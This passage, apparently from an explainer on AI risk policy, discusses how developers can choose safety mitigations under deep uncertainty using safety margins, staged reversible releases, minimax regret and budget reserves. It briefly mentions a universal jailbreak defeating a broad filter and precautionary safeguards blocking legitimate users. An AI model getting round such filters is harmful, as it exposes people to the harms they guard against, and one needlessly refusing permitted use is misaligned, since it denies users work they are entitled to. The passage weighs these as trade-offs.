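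Specialists may also overestimate the danger they study. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and say their own results agree with forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. An error that large could reverse a decision. In the invented example, the break-even chance of 2.7% a year is about 13% over five years. If a panel estimated the five-year chance of harm Y at 21%, the developer should fund the mitigation for Y, but if the true chance were 2.1%, it should fund the one for X.

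The study did not cover which mitigations work, and each expert had to imagine what "pragmatic" ones would be. A developer can use the study to check for empty cells in its own spreadsheet and fill each with a wide range.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Decision theorists use the term *deep uncertainty* when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. A developer in this position can still follow some practical rules.

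A developer can **keep a safety margin** by acting before a measurement reaches the danger level, or by assuming the model has a dangerous ability when tests can't rule it out, as companies did with biological weapons in 2025. Some safeguards will then block legitimate users to protect against abilities the model doesn't have. A margin also requires an initial estimate, so this approach doesn't help with a harm that nobody has tried to estimate.

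**Developers should release products in stages and keep each release reversible.** Uuk and colleagues describe starting with a few applications and users, then widening access as monitoring increases confidence. Suppose 10,000 people use a new product for a month without a serious incident. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate of serious incidents is below about three per 10,000 users a month. If it next admits 100,000 people, it should expect at most about 30 serious incidents in the following month, whereas going straight to ten million could lead to 3,000.

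Staged release delays the developer's revenue and the benefits to users. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the first ones, which is doubtful if the developer starts with vetted customers and criminals arrive later. Staging fails for harms that take years to appear, and a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Even a successful delay can be short. Anthropic released a general-use model of the same class about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, which left defenders little time to prepare.

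It matters that safeguards can be reversed too. Developers who act early are less likely to entrench a useless safeguard if they give each precautionary one a review date and remove it then unless someone can still justify it. The weakness of this approach is that the evidence needed to judge a safeguard may still be missing on its review date.

**Mitigations that help across many risks are preferable.** Saeri and colleagues note that securing a model's weights or filtering its answers can reduce several risks. Suppose a third mitigation, also costing $5m, removes 30% of harm X and 15% of harm Y. The table shows what each choice saves in a year and how far it could fall short of the best choice.

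| Mitigation | Saving if Y has a 1% chance | Saving if Y has a 5% chance | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against X only | $8m | $8m | $7m |
| Against Y only | $3m | $15m | $5m |
| Against both | $7.5m | $13.5m | $1.5m |

The broad mitigation is not the best choice in either column, but it is close to the best in both. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall is called *minimax regret*. People can use this rule without agreeing on which probability is right, but they do need to agree on which probabilities to consider. If they included a 20% chance of Y, the broad mitigation could fall short of the best option by $24m, and the rule would select the mitigation against Y only.

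Broad mitigations also create a single point of failure, because one universal jailbreak could defeat a filter that protects against many harms. And safeguards in a model cannot address every risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, suggests that risks driven by competition or market concentration may also require competition policy and labour protections.

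Kapoor and Narayanan want the broadest protection, *resilience*, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. These measures reduce risk whether or not an attacker uses AI, so they are useful even if fears about AI prove wrong. An AI company can contribute but cannot make a country resilient on its own, because resilience requires money and coordination from many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of providing either.

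**Developers should reserve part of their budget for missing measurements.** Without a reserve, a team developing a new test will usually lose funding to one that can already show results. The size of the reserve should depend on how much a test could improve later choices. If the developer could choose only between the mitigations for X and Y, and thought a 1% and a 5% chance of Y equally likely, a test that showed which was correct would be worth up to $2.5m. With the broad mitigation available, the test would be worth at most $1m, because the developer would already have a good option whatever the result.

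Money reserved for unmeasured risks can't be used to prevent harm elsewhere. The reserve fails if the harm is so rare that no affordable test could detect it, or if a developer keeps using the need for more research as a reason not to act. To avoid indefinite delay, the developer can set a deadline for finding a usable test for each risk. If there is none by then, it decides on a mitigation using its experts' best estimate of the range of possible harm.
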